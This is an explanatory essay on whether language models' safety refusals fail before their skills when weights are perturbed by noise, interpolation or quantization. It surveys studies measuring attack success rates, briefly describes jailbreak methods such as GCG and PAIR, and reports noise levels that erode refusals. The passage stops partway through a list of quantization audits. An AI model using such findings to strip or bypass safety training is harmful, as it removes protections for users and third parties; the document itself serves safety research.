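# Whether safety is more fragile than capability when a language model's weights are perturbed

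## What is compared, and what "more fragile" can mean

A large language model computes its replies using several billion numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, from which it learns language and facts. They then train it further to answer like an assistant and to refuse requests for harmful help, such as a tutorial on writing computer viruses. The part of this later training that concerns harm is called safety training or safety alignment, and the weights saved at the end of it are called the aligned checkpoint.

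Many aligned checkpoints are open-weight, and people who download them often change the weights. They round the weights to fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller graphics card, train them on their own data, or average them with the weights of a related model. Refusal may fail at smaller changes than arithmetic, coding and factual recall do. If it does, someone who gets right answers to a few sums and factual questions will probably conclude that the model is undamaged, even though its refusals have failed. Researchers who have studied whether refusal fails first disagree, partly about the facts and partly because "fragile" can refer to several different measurements.

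### Scores for safety and scores for skill

A safety metric is a score for how a model handles harmful requests. The usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered, so lower is safer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. The unmodified Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights had an ASR of 0.19% on all 520 requests, or one request. Under this kind of scoring, the refusal rate is 100% minus the ASR. It is easier to compare with capability scores because both fall as the model gets worse.

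A capability metric measures how well a model performs a task. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses AdvBench alongside three capability benchmarks that are common in this literature: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

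These scores have different floors. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses still gets about 25%, while the same model gets close to nothing on GSM8K or HumanEval. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale each score between its lowest and highest value, with 0.25 as the floor for MMLU. The rescaling changes when a skill counts as half gone. A model that starts at 65% on MMLU has lost half of its above-chance score when it falls to 45%, well before its raw score halves. The refusal rate does fall to zero in a ruined model, but partly just because nonsense contains no refusal phrases.

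Small samples also make the top of the curve imprecise. With 80 requests, each reply accounts for 1.25 percentage points of ASR, so a five-point rise represents four replies.

### The perturbation θ + αd

A weight perturbation replaces θ, the list of all the weights in the aligned checkpoint, with θ + αd, where d is a list of the same length that gives the direction of the change and the number α sets its size. The experimenter fixes d, starts from the original model at α = 0, moves α outward in steps (Peng and colleagues used 20 along each axis), and runs a safety metric and a capability metric at each step. This gives one curve per metric, and any claim about whether safety or capability is more fragile is a claim about how the curves compare.

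The direction d can come from three places:

- Random noise: every entry of d is an independent draw from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
- Rounding error: d is the quantized weights minus the original ones, quantization being the storage of each weight in fewer bits.
- The difference between two models: d = θ′ − θ, where θ′ holds the other model's weights.

When the target is a second model, θ + αd equals (1 − α)θ + αθ′, a weighted average of the two sets of weights, where α is the fraction of the way travelled from θ to θ′. Testing the models along that line is called interpolation. With rounding, the method and the number of bits determine the whole error, which corresponds to α = 1. An experimenter who wants a larger error has to round more coarsely, which also changes d.

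Results for one source of d do not carry over to another without further evidence, because in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions as √(2/(πn)) for n weights, which is about 1/100,000 for seven billion weights. Random noise therefore has almost no component along a specific change, such as the change from a pretrained model to the chat model trained from it. A checkpoint could still refuse requests after a large amount of noise is added, yet stop refusing them after a much shorter step toward another model.

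Safety can look more fragile than capability on one side of a random direction and less fragile on the other. Peng and colleagues show replies from the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model along one such direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a small budgeting sum and then began a guide to creating and distributing viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but failed to solve the sum, replying that the question lacked the necessary information. Peng and colleagues average their summary score over multiple directions, and found that three gave nearly the same average as eight.

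### Two ways of scaling noise

A random direction has no natural length, so the experimenter must choose one. Peng and colleagues scale the noise to each layer, a layer being one of the stacked stages through which the model passes its input. They divide the noise for layer i by its own length and multiply it by the length of that layer's weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. On this relative scale α = 0.1 means that the noise in every layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. Chen and colleagues use an absolute scale instead: one standard deviation σ for the noise on every weight, wherever the weight sits and however large it is.

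The argument for relative scaling goes back to *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017). In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Its response to a fixed amount of noise does change, because the noise is now smaller relative to the enlarged weights and larger relative to the shrunken ones. Li and colleagues showed that, as a result, plots of a network's error as its weights change can mostly reflect how large the weights are. They trained an image classifier twice, once with small and once with large batches of examples, and plotted the error along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated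 the training with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although the small-batch solution still did better on new images.

Li and colleagues limit the exact invariance to ReLU networks, and Llama 2 is not one. But the problem remains for transformers, because they can also be rescaled without changing any reply. For example, one can multiply the value matrix in an attention block by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10.

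A basin width measured in relative noise has no fixed equivalent in absolute noise. Let rᵢ be the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight in layer i. Relative noise of size α adds noise with a standard deviation of about α·rᵢ to each weight in the layer, while absolute noise adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, which is a relative disturbance of σ/rᵢ. If one layer has typical weights of 0.02 and another has typical weights of 0.1, absolute noise of σ = 0.003 disturbs the first by 15% and the second by 3%, so no single α corresponds to that σ. If a basin ends at α = 0.2 in one experiment and at σ = 0.003 in another, we can't tell from those numbers which basin is wider. Comparing absolute widths across models has the same problem, since a model with larger weights will tend to look sturdier.

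Comparing two metrics on one model, with one way of scaling the noise, is sounder because both metrics are measured under the same noise. The choice of scaling could still affect which metric degrades first. Absolute noise disturbs layers with small weights the most, so if refusal depended on those layers more than arithmetic did, refusal would look more fragile under absolute noise than under relative noise.

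Relative scaling is also a convention, and it has known faults. Li and colleagues normalize each filter (for an ordinary layer, the weights that feed one neuron), while Peng and colleagues normalize whole layers. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) covers normalization by weight, filter, layer and whole model, and reports that some networks' plotted values still explode under filter normalization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reached mostly the same conclusions with and without filter normalization, but its experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks, not language models. The choice of normalization may matter little for refusal and skill, but this needs to be tested.

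### Width, and three criteria of fragility

A basin is the region around a checkpoint θ in which a given metric stays nearly unchanged. Its width is the largest perturbation size at which the metric remains within a stated tolerance τ of its starting value. For a metric M and a perturbation direction d, the width is the largest a for which |M(θ + αd) − M(θ)| ≤ τ at every α from 0 to a. Chen and colleagues include such a tolerance in their definition of a basin. The tolerance must be stated because the width at one point is a different quantity from the width at twenty points, and models can rank differently on the two. A metric can also leave its basin by improving, but only losses count as fragility. Peng and colleagues saw accuracy on one MMLU subject, US foreign policy, rise slightly at α = 0.15.

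Width with a small tolerance measures where damage begins, and "more fragile" often means that a metric is the first to leave its starting value. This sense matters to someone who plans to compress a model lightly and wants nothing to change. "More fragile" can also mean that a metric is the first to halve, or the first to reach its floor. The last sense matters to someone worried that a model will remain competent after its refusals have disappeared. For coding, Chen and colleagues list separate noise levels at which the score starts to fall, has halved and reaches zero.

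VISAGE, the summary score that Peng and colleagues propose, instead measures a basin's average depth. With ASR as the metric, it is the average of 100 minus the ASR over perturbations between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, the range beyond which they found models completely broken. A shallow, wide basin can therefore have the same score as a deep, narrow one. Peng and colleagues leave a measure of width to future work.

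### An illustrative example

The three criteria can give three different answers for the same pair of curves, as in the following example with invented numbers.

In a simplified example, every test item has a decision margin, the amount by which the model favors refusing over complying with a harmful request, or the right answer over a wrong one on a skill question. A perturbation lowers all margins by the same amount s, and an item passes if its original margin exceeds s. Refusal margins have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation (spread) of 0.5, while capability margins have the same mean and a spread of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the share of items that pass is Φ((3 − s)/spread), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z.

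| Shift s | Refusal items that pass | Capability items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 31% |

Capability declines first, losing five points by s ≈ 0.6, whereas refusal doesn't lose five points until s ≈ 2.2. Both are at 50% when s = 3, but capability started at 93%, so it doesn't fall to half its starting value until s ≈ 3.2. After s = 3, refusal falls much faster, dropping below 5% at s ≈ 3.8, while capability doesn't drop below 5% until s ≈ 6.3. The average margin is the same for both, and the whole difference comes from the spread of the margins. Refusal items are similar to one another, so nearly all of them fail at about the same s. Capability questions range from very easy to barely solved, and the barely solved ones fail early.

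A smaller average margin for refusal would not settle which is more fragile either. If the mean refusal margin drops from 3 to 2, refusal is now the first to halve and the first to disappear by a wide gap, but capability is still the first to lose five points, at 0.6, compared with about 1.2 for refusal.

The common shift is the least realistic part of this example, since random noise should raise some margins and lower others. If the pushes average zero and have a spread of t, the passing share becomes Φ(3/√(spread² + t²)), where "spread" is that of the original margins. This share falls toward 50% for both metrics but never below it. Capability still loses its five points slightly sooner, at t ≈ 1.5 compared with 1.75 for refusal. For a two-way choice such as refusal to fall to zero, the pushes have to be mostly in one direction, or the scorer has to count broken output as compliance.

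Experiments on real models give some support to the general shape of the curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) added noise to hidden states, the intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. Accuracy held roughly steady at low noise, fell steeply, then levelled off near chance. An S-shaped curve fitted every model tested with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.94. However, the noise was added to hidden states rather than weights, and the margins can't be inferred from the fit because many different distributions of margins would produce an S-shaped curve.

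Peng and colleagues describe a pattern like the one in the invented table when noise is added to a model's weights. Refusal stays level near the checkpoint and then drops abruptly, while MMLU scores decline gradually. From the same measurements, one reader could call safety more fragile because of that abrupt drop, and another could call capability more fragile because MMLU scores fall first. A claim that safety is more fragile therefore needs a stated criterion before anyone can test it.

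## Random noise in weights and activations

Random noise is the least selective way to disturb a model, because its direction isn't chosen to affect refusals or any skill. If refusal still fails first, the reason must lie in the model or in the scoring. Two teams measured safety and skill around the same models under weight noise and reached different conclusions. Peng and colleagues saw refusal disappear abruptly while skill declined gradually, and concluded that the basin is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues found basins for safety, coding, arithmetic and general knowledge. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in two of their three models and much narrower in the third.

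### Refusal in four chat models

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models: Llama 2 chat, Mistral Instruct v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5, with seven billion weights each, and Llama 3 Instruct, with eight billion. They used each model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Llama 3 has no default, so they gave it Llama 2's. They turned off random sampling so that the same weights always give the same reply to the same request.

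All four models show the abrupt loss of refusal, though their basins differ in depth and width. The unmodified models have similar ASRs on the full list of 520 requests, at 0.19% for Llama 2, 0.38% for Llama 3, 1.15% for Mistral and 2.5% for Vicuna. The differences are clearer when averaged over perturbed copies, with Llama 3 safest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. The version of Llama 2 chat with 13 billion weights has a wider basin than the smaller one.

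Counting stock refusal phrases could produce a step by itself if noise changed the wording of refusals all at once. Peng and colleagues therefore scored the replies again with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and got a similar basin. They also got similar shapes with a second set of requests, which covers 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The step evidently doesn't depend on AdvBench or on one list of phrases.

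The VISAGE scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Peng and colleagues score Vicuna v1.5 at 73.26 in one comparison and 77.37 in another, apparently with the same model and prompt. A gap of about four points between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference.

### Knowledge, sums and fluency around Llama 2

Peng and colleagues report capability results only for the smaller Llama 2 chat model, along a single random direction. They tested it on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, high-school US history and US foreign policy. In their abstract, they describe capability as highest at the original weights and gradually declining from there. The appendix doesn't fully support this, since accuracy rises slightly at α = 0.15 in foreign policy and peaks at α = 0.2 in abstract algebra.

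These late peaks are probably due to chance, not to noise improving the model's algebra. The abstract algebra test has 100 questions with four options each, so a few answers that become correct by luck can create a peak, especially for a model that scores close to guessing. But sampling error also weakens the claim that skill starts to decline immediately. A curve that is as high at 0.2 as at zero could be a flat basin plus sampling error. Distinguishing a gradual decline from a flat stretch would require more questions and several random directions, and skill was measured along only one.

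As the noise increases, Llama 2 stops refusing before it stops writing ordinary English. Peng and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, using the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a general test for chat assistants. Perplexity stays low until |α| exceeds about 0.4, by which point the ASR is already high. At α = ±0.5, the model produces only fragments of words and sentences, which still count as successful attacks.

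In the sample replies at α = ±0.25, the wrong answer to the sum reads as smoothly as the right one. Since a bell-shaped distribution is symmetric, −d is as likely a draw as d, so the two sides are in effect two random perturbations of the same size with opposite outcomes. We cannot tell which ability is more fragile at that distance from a single draw, or from one sum and one harmful request.

### The same weights with different prompts

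The width and depth of a safety basin depend heavily on the system prompt, which is separate from the weights. Peng and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with different system prompts and compared the VISAGE scores, where higher means safer.

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | none exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
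| Mistral Instruct v0.1, 7B | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, 7B | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna v1.3, 7B | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna v1.5, 7B | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Mistral v0.1 loses 53 points when its default prompt is removed, even though its weights and the noise stay the same. That prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content, which accounts for much of what looks like a robust basin in the model. Llama 2 loses less than five points, so its refusals seem to depend mostly on training. Peng and colleagues write that the Llama 2 prompt improves safety in every model, which is true compared with no prompt, but Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 score lower with it than with their own default prompts.

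A comparison of safety with capability can depend heavily on the prompt used to test safety. Mistral v0.1's safety would look extremely fragile next to any capability if the model were tested without its prompt, although most of the failure would be present before any noise was added.

Noise can also make a model safer against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Peng and colleagues took jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Some were made with GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of text that makes it comply. Others were made with PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request until it works. The collection had only six prompts recorded as effective against Llama 2 chat, and four of them worked when Peng and colleagues tried them, an attack success rate of 67%. The rate was much lower for slightly perturbed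 copies of the model. The same thing happened with Vicuna.

This may be because the attacker fitted these prompts closely to one set of weights, so a small change spoils the fit. Six prompts are too few to estimate the size of the effect, since each one accounts for 17 percentage points. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise before each reply as a simple defence, but point out that an attacker could respond by fitting the prompt to several noisy copies at once. With no system prompt, some perturbed copies of Vicuna also resisted ordinary harmful requests better than the original did. Noise tends to undo whatever behaviour the weights are unusually well tuned for, which in a model under attack can be compliance with harmful requests.

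### Four abilities in three newer models

Chen and colleagues added absolute noise to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model, then tested safety, coding, arithmetic and what they call basic capability, measured by MMLU. In every model, all four scores stayed nearly level as noise increased, then collapsed over a fairly short range. The range over which scores stayed nearly level, called the basin, was always widest for MMLU, though in some cases other basins were as wide.

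The safety basin was not consistently the narrowest. In Llama and Qwen it was about as wide as the MMLU basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral the safety basin was much smaller than the MMLU basin. Chen and colleagues infer that further training is more likely to erase coding skill in Llama and Qwen, and more likely to compromise safety in Mistral. They attribute the differences to the model and its training settings but don't identify which part of Mistral's training is responsible. One possible cause is that Mistral's refusal was weak to begin with, given how much the system prompt matters to the Mistral models that Peng and colleagues tested.

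In the raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B, safety stays constant up to σ = 0.001, while arithmetic and MMLU stay constant up to σ = 0.0015. Safety is therefore the first of the three to change, even though its basin as a whole is about as wide as MMLU's. If the noise rose in steps of 0.0005, as these numbers suggest, the difference is only one step.

It is harder to tell whether coding is still inside its basin at σ = 0.0015. The discussion of the raw scores gives a plateau of 0.88 to 0.89, but the table lists 0.86 at that noise level, a drop of about three to five of HumanEval's 164 problems. Coding would be outside its basin with a tolerance of one percentage point but inside it with a tolerance of five.

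Chen and colleagues also report, based on a statistical test, that Qwen2.5-7B has a safety basin at σ = 0.003, three times the noise at which the raw score stops being constant. Both figures can be right if the test used a looser tolerance. In that case, comparing safety at 0.003 with arithmetic at 0.0015 would make safety look twice as robust only because the tolerances differ.

Chen and colleagues got nearly identical curves from different random directions, so they treat one draw of noise as representative. The opposite replies at α = ±0.25 in Llama 2 seem to conflict with this. The two observations can both be true if the draw has little effect on an average over hundreds of prompts but a large effect on any single prompt near the edge of the basin. Another possible explanation is that the newer models are less sensitive to the draw.

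Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that larger models tolerated more noise. The conference version of their work, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026), presents this trend as one of its main findings. The larger Llama 2 model also had a wider basin. However, part of the trend could come from the absolute noise scale if the typical size of a weight changes with model size. The Llama 2 comparison avoids this problem by using relative noise, but it covers only two models. A wider basin for both safety and capability also doesn't show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks with model size.

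### What a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a basin measured with random noise limits the damage in every direction, including the worst one. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, of copies of the model with noise of standard deviation σ, and let Δ be the length of any further change to the weights. After that change, the average score of the noisy copies is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ)

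where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The idea behind the proof is that two overlapping clouds of noisy models share most of their members. If someone moves the center of the cloud by much less than σ, nearly all the models in the new cloud could just as well have come from the old one, and so the average score can't have changed much.

The limit is very small in practice. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to one half when Δ = 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of weights, which is about 250 for seven billion weights. A random step of that length does the model little harm, but it is around 65,000 times longer than the chosen step the theorem covers. The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy copies, so a user who runs the original weights needs an additional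 argument.

The gap between the two lengths reflects how weak random noise is. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the most damaging direction in each of their three models, and gave the change the same length as random noise. Every score was already at its worst at the smallest step they plotted, so the four curves overlap and don't show whether safety or skill fails first. Random noise can show the order only because it does much less damage at the same length.

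### Averages over noise and single draws

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training models to withstand perturbations, describes safety as more fragile than either team does. It reports that light noise in the weights or activations substantially weakens safety. Its tests included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the best VISAGE score of the four models that Peng and colleagues compared. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can keep refusing for some distance from its original weights and still stop at a noise level that an engineer would call light. Llama 3's VISAGE score also drops by nine points when the system prompt is removed. A substantial rise in ASR could also accompany an equal loss of capability, so it doesn't by itself show whether safety fails first.

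Liu and colleagues do supply a useful way to express how much noise hurts. They define a robustness gap

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where f is the loss on safety data (a number that rises as the model handles harmful requests worse), v is a random direction, ρ is the size of the noise and E is the average over draws of v. One could put a loss on arithmetic in place of f and compare the two gaps.

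What the gap measures at small noise follows from a standard expansion. For one draw, the change in loss is roughly

ρ · (g · v) + ½ρ² · (vᵀHv)

where g is the gradient, or slope, of the loss and H is the matrix of its curvatures. The first term reverses its sign when v becomes −v, so it cancels in the average. The second term doesn't, and its average is ½ρ² times the sum of the curvatures. An average over many draws therefore detects only curvature. Doubling a small amount of noise roughly quadruples the average damage, which is one reason for a curve to look flat at first and then turn down.

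In a single draw, by contrast, the slope term can dominate, which would push a model toward compliance on one side of a random direction and toward refusal on the other. The replies at α = ±0.25 fit this pattern, although the expansion is at best a rough guide at that distance. An engineer who adds noise to a model once and then ships it gets a single draw, which can be harmful even when the averaged basin looks safe.

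### Harmful replies under activation noise

Researchers can also add noise to a model's activations, or hidden states. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and adds new random noise to the activations of every layer each time the model runs. It tests chat models with 2 to 27 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. The models received harmful instructions from a set that models usually refuse, and Llama Guard 2 judged their replies.

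Noise raised the share of unsafe replies in most of the models, by up to 27%. The increase was statistically significant over 12 trials (p < 0.001). Reported effect sizes reach 9.29 standard deviations, but the standard deviation here measures variation between repeated trials. Trials that reuse the same prompts differ little, so even a moderate rise in unsafe replies can produce a very large effect size.

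Shahani and Scheutz used trial and error to choose a noise range for each model, keeping levels that clearly changed the score but left the model's text readable. Requiring readable text rules out models that appear unsafe only because they produce gibberish. But levels chosen for changing the score were bound to show some effect, so the significance tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The more interesting finding is that most of the models had a noise level at which refusals weakened but sentences stayed intact, as Llama 2 did under weight noise.

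Qwen2.5 had no such range. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. Shahani and Scheutz connect this to a later stage of reinforcement learning in its training, contrasting it with the preceding version, Qwen2. They did not train a model with and without that stage, so the explanation is a guess. The observation agrees with the weight-noise results, in which the Qwen2.5 safety basin was about as wide as its MMLU basin, although the two experiments used different kinds of noise and different scorers.

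Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Gemma with seven billion weights was less resistant than Gemma with two billion, while the newer Gemma 2 with 27 billion was much more resistant. Under weight noise, the trend with size was steady. The models also differ in generation and training, and either difference could hide an effect of size.

Two models were unsuitable for the main question because they already answered most of the harmful requests without noise, which left few refusals for noise to remove. Mistral 7B Instruct answered 70%. A version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answered 71%, compared with 1% before that training.

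### Skill under activation noise

Shahani and Scheutz also measured mathematics under activation noise, but on different checkpoints from those they tested for refusals. In one experiment they fine-tuned the pretrained two-billion-weight Gemma model on GSM8K, varying the number of passes and distinct examples, and then applied the same range of noise they had used on the chat version. More training improved arithmetic at low noise, but at high noise the models scored similarly regardless of how they had been trained.

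This is the closest their work comes to a like-for-like comparison, since both models come from the same pretrained weights and received the same noise. Arithmetic learned by fine-tuning deteriorated in the same noise range as the chat model's refusals. If that holds generally, whatever a model learned last may be more fragile than what it learned earlier. The experiment can't confirm this, because the chat model wasn't scored on arithmetic and the arithmetic model has no refusals.

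The other experiment used the DeepSeek-trained Llama on 15 questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The results under noise are averages over five runs:

| Noise σ | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 3.2 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.006 | 3.8 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
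| 0.008 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |

Shahani and Scheutz conclude that reasoning remains largely intact, partly from reading solutions in which the equations and the order of the steps were preserved but individual calculations were wrong. The number of correct answers supports this conclusion up to σ = 0.006. At 0.007 the model has lost more than half of its correct answers, and at 0.008 it has lost four fifths.

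Most attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, with or without noise, so the total number of right answers understates the damage. Without noise, four of the five finished answers were right. At σ = 0.004, about half were right (3.2 out of 6.2). The total fell only from 4 to 3.2 partly because the model finished more often. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that noise broke the loops in which the model keeps rechecking its work. These numbers are uncertain because there were so few questions, but they don't support the idea that competition mathematics is especially resistant to noise.

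This table and the rise in harmful replies do not together show that safety fails while reasoning survives. The model tested on AIME answered most harmful requests before any noise was added, so its results cannot show that refusal fails first. The models whose refusals did weaken were not given a comparable test of skill; their text only had to be readable.

### From activations back to weights

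Activation noise has a simple relation to weight noise. A layer with the weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. If noise E is added to the weights, the output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

so the next part of the model receives the old activations plus an error, Ex. An experiment that adds noise to activations imitates this error. Chen and colleagues use a similar equivalence in the opposite direction: under certain conditions, a change to the first layer's weights has the same effect on a given prompt as some change to its input. They argue from this that weights which are easy to damage go together with prompts that are easy to attack.

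Weight noise of a given size generally produces activation noise of a different size. If every entry of E has standard deviation s, then every entry of Ex has standard deviation s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. If x has 3,600 entries of typical size 1, its length is 60, so weight noise of 0.001 becomes activation noise of 0.06. The σ of 0.003 in one set of experiments and the σ of 0.006 in the other therefore can't be compared directly, because one measures noise in weights and the other measures noise in activations.

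Relative noise is easier to interpret. When the noise E has α times the norm of W, an input with no special relation to W gets an output error about α times as large as the output. At α = 0.25, the error at each layer would be about a quarter as large as the output, and it would pass through dozens of layers. Llama 2 still writes fluent sentences at this noise level, which suggests that its real inputs lie mostly along directions in which W responds strongly and the noise matters less.

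More importantly, weight noise stays fixed while activation noise changes at every step. Under fixed noise, two inputs x and x′ receive errors whose correlation equals the cosine of the angle between them. Harmful requests with similar internal representations therefore receive similar errors, so one draw of the noise can push many of them toward compliance together and make the refusal rate collapse. Activation noise pushes each request separately, some toward compliance and others toward refusal, so a refusal rate that starts near 100% should fall more gradually. The limited increases that Shahani and Scheutz found are consistent with this explanation, although their restriction to readable output would also have kept the increases small.

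Activation noise is redrawn for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a long answer has more chances to go wrong than a short one. A refusal is usually settled within a few words, while a competition problem in the AIME experiment can take up to 16,384 tokens, any of which could introduce an error that spoils the result. Fixed weight noise is drawn once and affects both tasks. Experiments with activation noise can therefore show that refusals are sensitive to small internal errors and can weaken while language stays intact, but they cannot measure the width of a basin in the weights or show which of two metrics would fail first when the weights are perturbed.

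### Which metric fails first

If failure means moving away from the starting value, whether safety or capability fails first depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, safety fails first, at σ = 0.001 compared with 0.0015 for arithmetic and MMLU, but the margin is narrow and a looser tolerance could reverse the order. In Llama 2 chat, capability fails first according to the summary by Peng and colleagues, but this is uncertain because neither the algebra score nor the foreign-policy score had fallen when α reached 0.15 to 0.2. Judging by the extent of the basins, coding fails first in Llama-3.1-8B, and safety fails before MMLU performance in the Mistral model.

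The scores that Chen and colleagues measured fall steeply. Once a score has clearly left its basin, a little more noise halves it and brings it near its floor. Whether failure means a halved score or a score near its floor, coding probably fails before safety in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and safety and MMLU probably fail at about the same noise. In Mistral, safety fails well before MMLU.

In Llama 2 chat, refusal probably reaches its floor before capability does, since it disappears almost completely while MMLU is still declining and perplexity is still low. It is less certain which halves first. The curves suggest refusal, but in the sample replies at α = +0.25, the model already got the sum wrong while still refusing the harmful request.

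## Audits of quantized models

Unlike random noise, quantization is a weight perturbation that people commonly apply to models they want to use. Each quantized version, or build, is a single perturbation. An audit compares a build with the original model on harmful requests and ordinary tasks. In published audits, the reported effects range from almost no change in refusals to the loss of most refusals with little decline in answer quality.

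### What rounding does to a weight

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.07. Four bits can encode 16 values, so a simple quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels spaced 0.01 apart across that range. A weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03, an error of −0.004, and no weight in the group changes by more than 0.005. Eight bits give 256 levels over the same range, which makes the steps 17 times smaller.

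A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the largest weight were 0.67 instead of 0.07, the 16 levels would be 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.034 would round to 0.02. Quantization methods differ mainly in how they limit this error.

The GGUF formats are used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. They split the weights into small blocks with a separate scale for each, so a large weight reduces the precision of only its own block. A format's name gives the approximate number of bits per weight. For example, Q4_K_M stores most weights in about four bits and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Quantizing a model to the basic formats doesn't require sample text.

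AWQ and GPTQ use sample text, called calibration data. AWQ runs it through the model to find which inputs to each layer tend to be large, because errors in the weights that multiply those inputs do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and cancels the scaling afterwards. For example, rounding 0.034 to two decimal places gives 0.03, an error of 0.004. Doubling it first gives 0.068, which rounds to 0.07, and halving that gives 0.035, an error of 0.001. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. A weight of 0.034 may therefore end up at 0.04 if the weights before it were rounded down.

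### Five audits and their measurements

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the widest comparison of safety and quality on the same quantized builds. It covers six models with one to seven billion weights (two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral 7B), in GGUF formats from eight bits down to two and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Each build received 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts. Gemma 3 12B labelled the safety replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them, agreeing on 89.9%. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

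Kadadekar gives no confidence intervals for the changes in refusal rate. The changes listed for the worst builds are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each rate was measured on 220 prompts. If so, and if two versions are treated as independent samples, the sampling error on the difference between them is at most about nine points either way. Losses of 11 to 14 points are only slightly larger than that, while losses of 60 points are far larger.

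For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,067 difficult safety questions and used a language model to judge the answers, after checking it against human ratings. In the first version of the paper, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.2 at four and two bits. They also scored the same quantized models on HotPotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several documents, but gave no intervals for those scores. A later version covers 66 quantized variants of four models.

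The other three audits differ more in design:

- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested Llama 2 chat 7B and Gemma 7B at eight and four bits. They measured ASR on AdvBench and general helpfulness on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Their main results table gives no intervals.
- Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, compared nine models at full precision, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ. Six language models judged about 322,000 replies, or 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing words). Their headline results concern safety alone.
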